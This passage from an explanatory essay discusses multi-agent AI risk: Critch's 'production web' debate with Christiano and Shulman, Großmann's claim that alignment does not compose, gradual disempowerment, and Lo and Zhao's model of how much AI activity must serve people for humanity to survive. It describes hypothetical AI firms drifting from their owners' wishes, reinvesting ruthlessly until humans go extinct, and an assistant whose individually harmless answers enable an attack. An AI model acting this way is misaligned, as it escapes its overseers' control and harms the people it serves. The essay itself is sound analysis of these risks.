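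Paul Christiano replied that the machines in the story sounded misaligned in the ordinary sense. An AI chief executive that was trying to help its shareholders would tell the board where things were heading. If oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for people as to build factories. Critch's story also describes the firms' true objectives as opaque products of training, which suggests that nobody had managed to align them.

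Critch replied that alignment could be lost gradually. At first, the AI executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree to stop. Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment, because the system keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting further from what they really want.

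They also disagreed about how much firms would lose by looking after people. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while one group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the group would do even better than that, keeping a fraction

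10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of its original share. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run. But Critch worried that ruthless firms would have an advantage early on, and that more careful investors would find it easiest to copy them or buy their shares.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that governments could intervene. The major powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest and capable AI advisers would tell leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die, and a handful of governments could make a deal. He conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, but thought they probably wouldn't.

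Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Critch's AI executive follows its instructions, whereas Christiano expects an aligned system to serve the interests behind them. The rest of the dispute is about whether well-advised people can make an agreement and keep it. In the factory example, Christiano and Shulman would expect the AI advisers to help arrange for 300 factories to close in time, while Critch would expect the owners to keep their factories open as the talks dragged on.

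Christiano's reply also requires more than intent alignment, because a system can try to help and still fail to foresee a disaster, like the system that poisoned the air while trying to clean it. One commenter imagined two loyal but incompetent military systems, each of which persuades its government in good faith to make automatic threats that lead to a war nobody can stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over their weapons to systems so bad at forecasting. The reply is most convincing for the slow versions of the production web, in which advisers have years to warn of the danger, and less convincing for a war that lasts an hour, when good advice may come too late.

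A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a similar story but attributed the outcome to a failure of alignment. One reader observed that both stories depend on failures of alignment and coordination, and become much less plausible if either is missing. Under the survival definition, the web is misaligned whichever failure people blame. The definition therefore helps people agree that something has gone terribly wrong, but it doesn't help researchers decide which failure to work on.

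### Does alignment carry over to groups?

Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. In one of the experiments he cites, researchers built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, pressure to conform could push a whole population of agents towards the opposite of the opinion each held by default. In a third, changing only the order in which agents interacted led the group to substantially different decisions.

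As Großmann acknowledges, these studies use different meanings of "aligned", and none shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. So they don't refute Christiano, who could reply that better agents would form better groups. But they show that developers can't assume a group is safe because they trained each member to be safe.

The agents' surroundings can also cause problems. Großmann describes police software that sends more officers to one district. They record more crime there, so the software sends even more officers. In another example, a small group of hackers would normally give up on an unfamiliar system, but an AI assistant explains the system's design, interprets its logs and adapts some existing code. Each answer is permissible by itself, but together they make the attack possible.

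Großmann recommends watching how AI affects society after its release, simulating how agents compete and cooperate, and preparing institutions to respond quickly. For example, if agents flood a public office with applications, developers and officials should work together to fix the problem. This approach works better for harms that people can notice and repair than for extinction.

### When people stop being needed

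Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and others extended the worry from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments have had to take account of people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems fill these roles, people could gradually lose their influence without any machine seizing power.

Christiano's objection also applies here. People with loyal and capable AI advisers could notice that they were losing influence and act while they still had votes and property. However, they would have to want to act, and relying on AI might be more convenient at every step.

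*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts a related idea into an evolutionary model. People can either keep the ability to manage without AI or come to depend on it. Independence lowers their reproduction by a fraction *c* in normal times, but only independent people have descendants when AI systems fail. If AI systems fail with probability *q* in each generation, natural selection favours a population in which a share *q*/*c* of people stay independent, or everyone if *q* is larger than *c*.

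With a cost of 30 per cent and a 9 per cent chance of failure, that share is 30 per cent. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, the share must exceed 40 per cent for people to control AI well enough to make helpful behaviour advantageous. People would therefore lose effective control without deciding to give it up. More reliable AI would make this worse, because people would have less reason to prepare for failures. In reality, people can teach their children to be self-reliant or pass laws that require it, so evolution need not determine the outcome.

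### How much AI activity has to help people?

In their main model, Lo and Zhao work out what share of AI activity must benefit people for humanity to survive. They divide AI into *instances*, each a fixed amount of computing power. An "aligned" instance uses some of its resources to serve people, while a "self-directed" one uses everything it has to make more instances. An AI can be intent-aligned and still be self-directed. For example, a company in the production web might obey its owners perfectly and reinvest every penny in new machines.

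The human population grows in each generation at the rate

*γ* + *Λ*[*fb* − (1 − *f*)*h*].

Here *γ* is the growth rate without AI, *f* is the aligned share of AI activity, *b* measures the benefit of aligned activity, and *h* measures the harm of self-directed activity. *Λ* measures how strongly AI affects people. It rises from zero towards a maximum, *Λ*ₘ, as AI instances come to outnumber people.

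Lo and Zhao assume that the AI population can outgrow humanity even without human help, so its influence keeps rising if people stop thriving. Setting human growth to zero at the maximum influence gives the required share:

*f*(required) = (*h* − *γ*/*Λ*ₘ)/(*b* + *h*).

If the actual share stays above this, both populations grow without limit. If it stays below, humanity dies out.

If *γ* is 0.2 and *b*, *h* and *Λ*ₘ are all 1, the required share is 40 per cent. With only 30 per cent of AI activity aligned, human growth at maximum influence is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the population shrinks by about 18 per cent in each generation. But while AI is scarce, with *Λ* at 0.1, growth is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. The human population could therefore grow at first alongside a mixture of AI systems that would later drive it to extinction.

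The actual aligned share depends on what helps AI systems multiply. In the model, all the instances in a family share software and infrastructure, so they can fail together. People then prefer to restore the instances that helped them, so helping people acts as insurance. Suppose people always recognise helpful instances but offer them no other reward, and AI can't repair itself. Evolution then favours an aligned share equal to the chance of a failure in a training cycle divided by the fraction of its resources an instance uses to help people. If failures happen in 2 per cent of training cycles and helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, the share is 20 per cent. Once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, the favoured share falls to zero.

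People also have a reason to leave the checking to others, because working out which systems deserve help takes effort and everyone enjoys the benefits. If the people who check gain nothing extra, they gradually disappear from the population, and the systems then lose their incentive to help people.

Chance can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran simulations in which a larger human population could restore more AI systems, giving AI more reason to help people. The required aligned share was 32 per cent. In one run, five failures during the first human generation slowed the growth of AI, and the aligned share passed 32 per cent in the fourth generation. In another run with the same starting point, there was only one early failure, AI spread faster, and humanity declined towards extinction. The aligned share passed the threshold within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

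Lo and Zhao describe their results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of the numbers. They also assume that self-directed activity harms people and, in most of the model, that AI behaviour adapts immediately to new conditions. When they sampled 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, the aligned share was high enough in only 2.4 per cent. Adding a reward for helpful behaviour, worth 20 per cent of what an instance normally produces, raised this to 36.4 per cent. Neither figure is the probability that humanity will survive, because the ranges were only illustrative. Still, the difference suggests that continuously rewarding AI systems for helpful work could be much more effective than only rescuing them after a failure.

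Dying out in this model also doesn't mean being unable to survive. Lo and Zhao mostly calculate what happens if people follow a fixed policy or if evolution shapes their behaviour, not what people could achieve if they tried. If people could have saved themselves by rewarding helpful systems more generously but never did, the AI population would be extinctive but not unsurvivable.

### Which system is misaligned?

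Suppose the 800 factories are so well defended that nobody can close any of them. Together they are unsurvivable, so the collection is misaligned, but people could easily survive any one of them alone. If a factory is to blame only when humanity would have survived without it, none of the 800 is to blame. If we instead blame the factory added when humanity lost its last chance to survive, we single out the 501st, even though it is exactly like the 500 before it.

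If any collection counts as a system, then the 800 factories plus a chess program are also a system that people can't survive, even though the chess program does no harm. One could exclude it by considering only groups that people can't survive but could if any one member were missing. Any 501 of the factories form such a group, so every factory belongs to many of these groups, while the chess program belongs to none. By this test all 800 factories contribute to the disaster, including the first.

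A person can contribute to a disaster without deserving blame for it. Großmann points out that negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted. The owner of the first factory may have had no reason to expect hundreds more, whereas the owner of the 700th could have known how many there already were. Großmann also wants anyone who deploys AI agents, or gives them resources, to remain identifiable and accountable for the effects. This would be difficult in the production web, where regulators lose track of the companies' transactions at stage 4.

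Critch's post offers two explanations of how humanity died in the production web. In one, many agents each played a significant part and none was the main cause. In the other, competitive pressure gradually removed people from control and then drove them extinct. Critch considers both correct, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the human body, but each supports a different remedy. The first supports giving every AI system a strong preference against human extinction, and the second supports reducing the pressure to compete. Critch thinks people arguably need both remedies. For example, if 300 of the factories' AI systems refused to run, everyone would live. But unless the pressure to compete eased, their owners would be tempted to replace them with systems that didn't refuse.

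Inspecting the factories separately wouldn't help, because each of the 800 companies could truthfully certify that people would survive its factory alone. A regulator would have to limit the total, as fisheries authorities do when they cap the combined catch of all boats.
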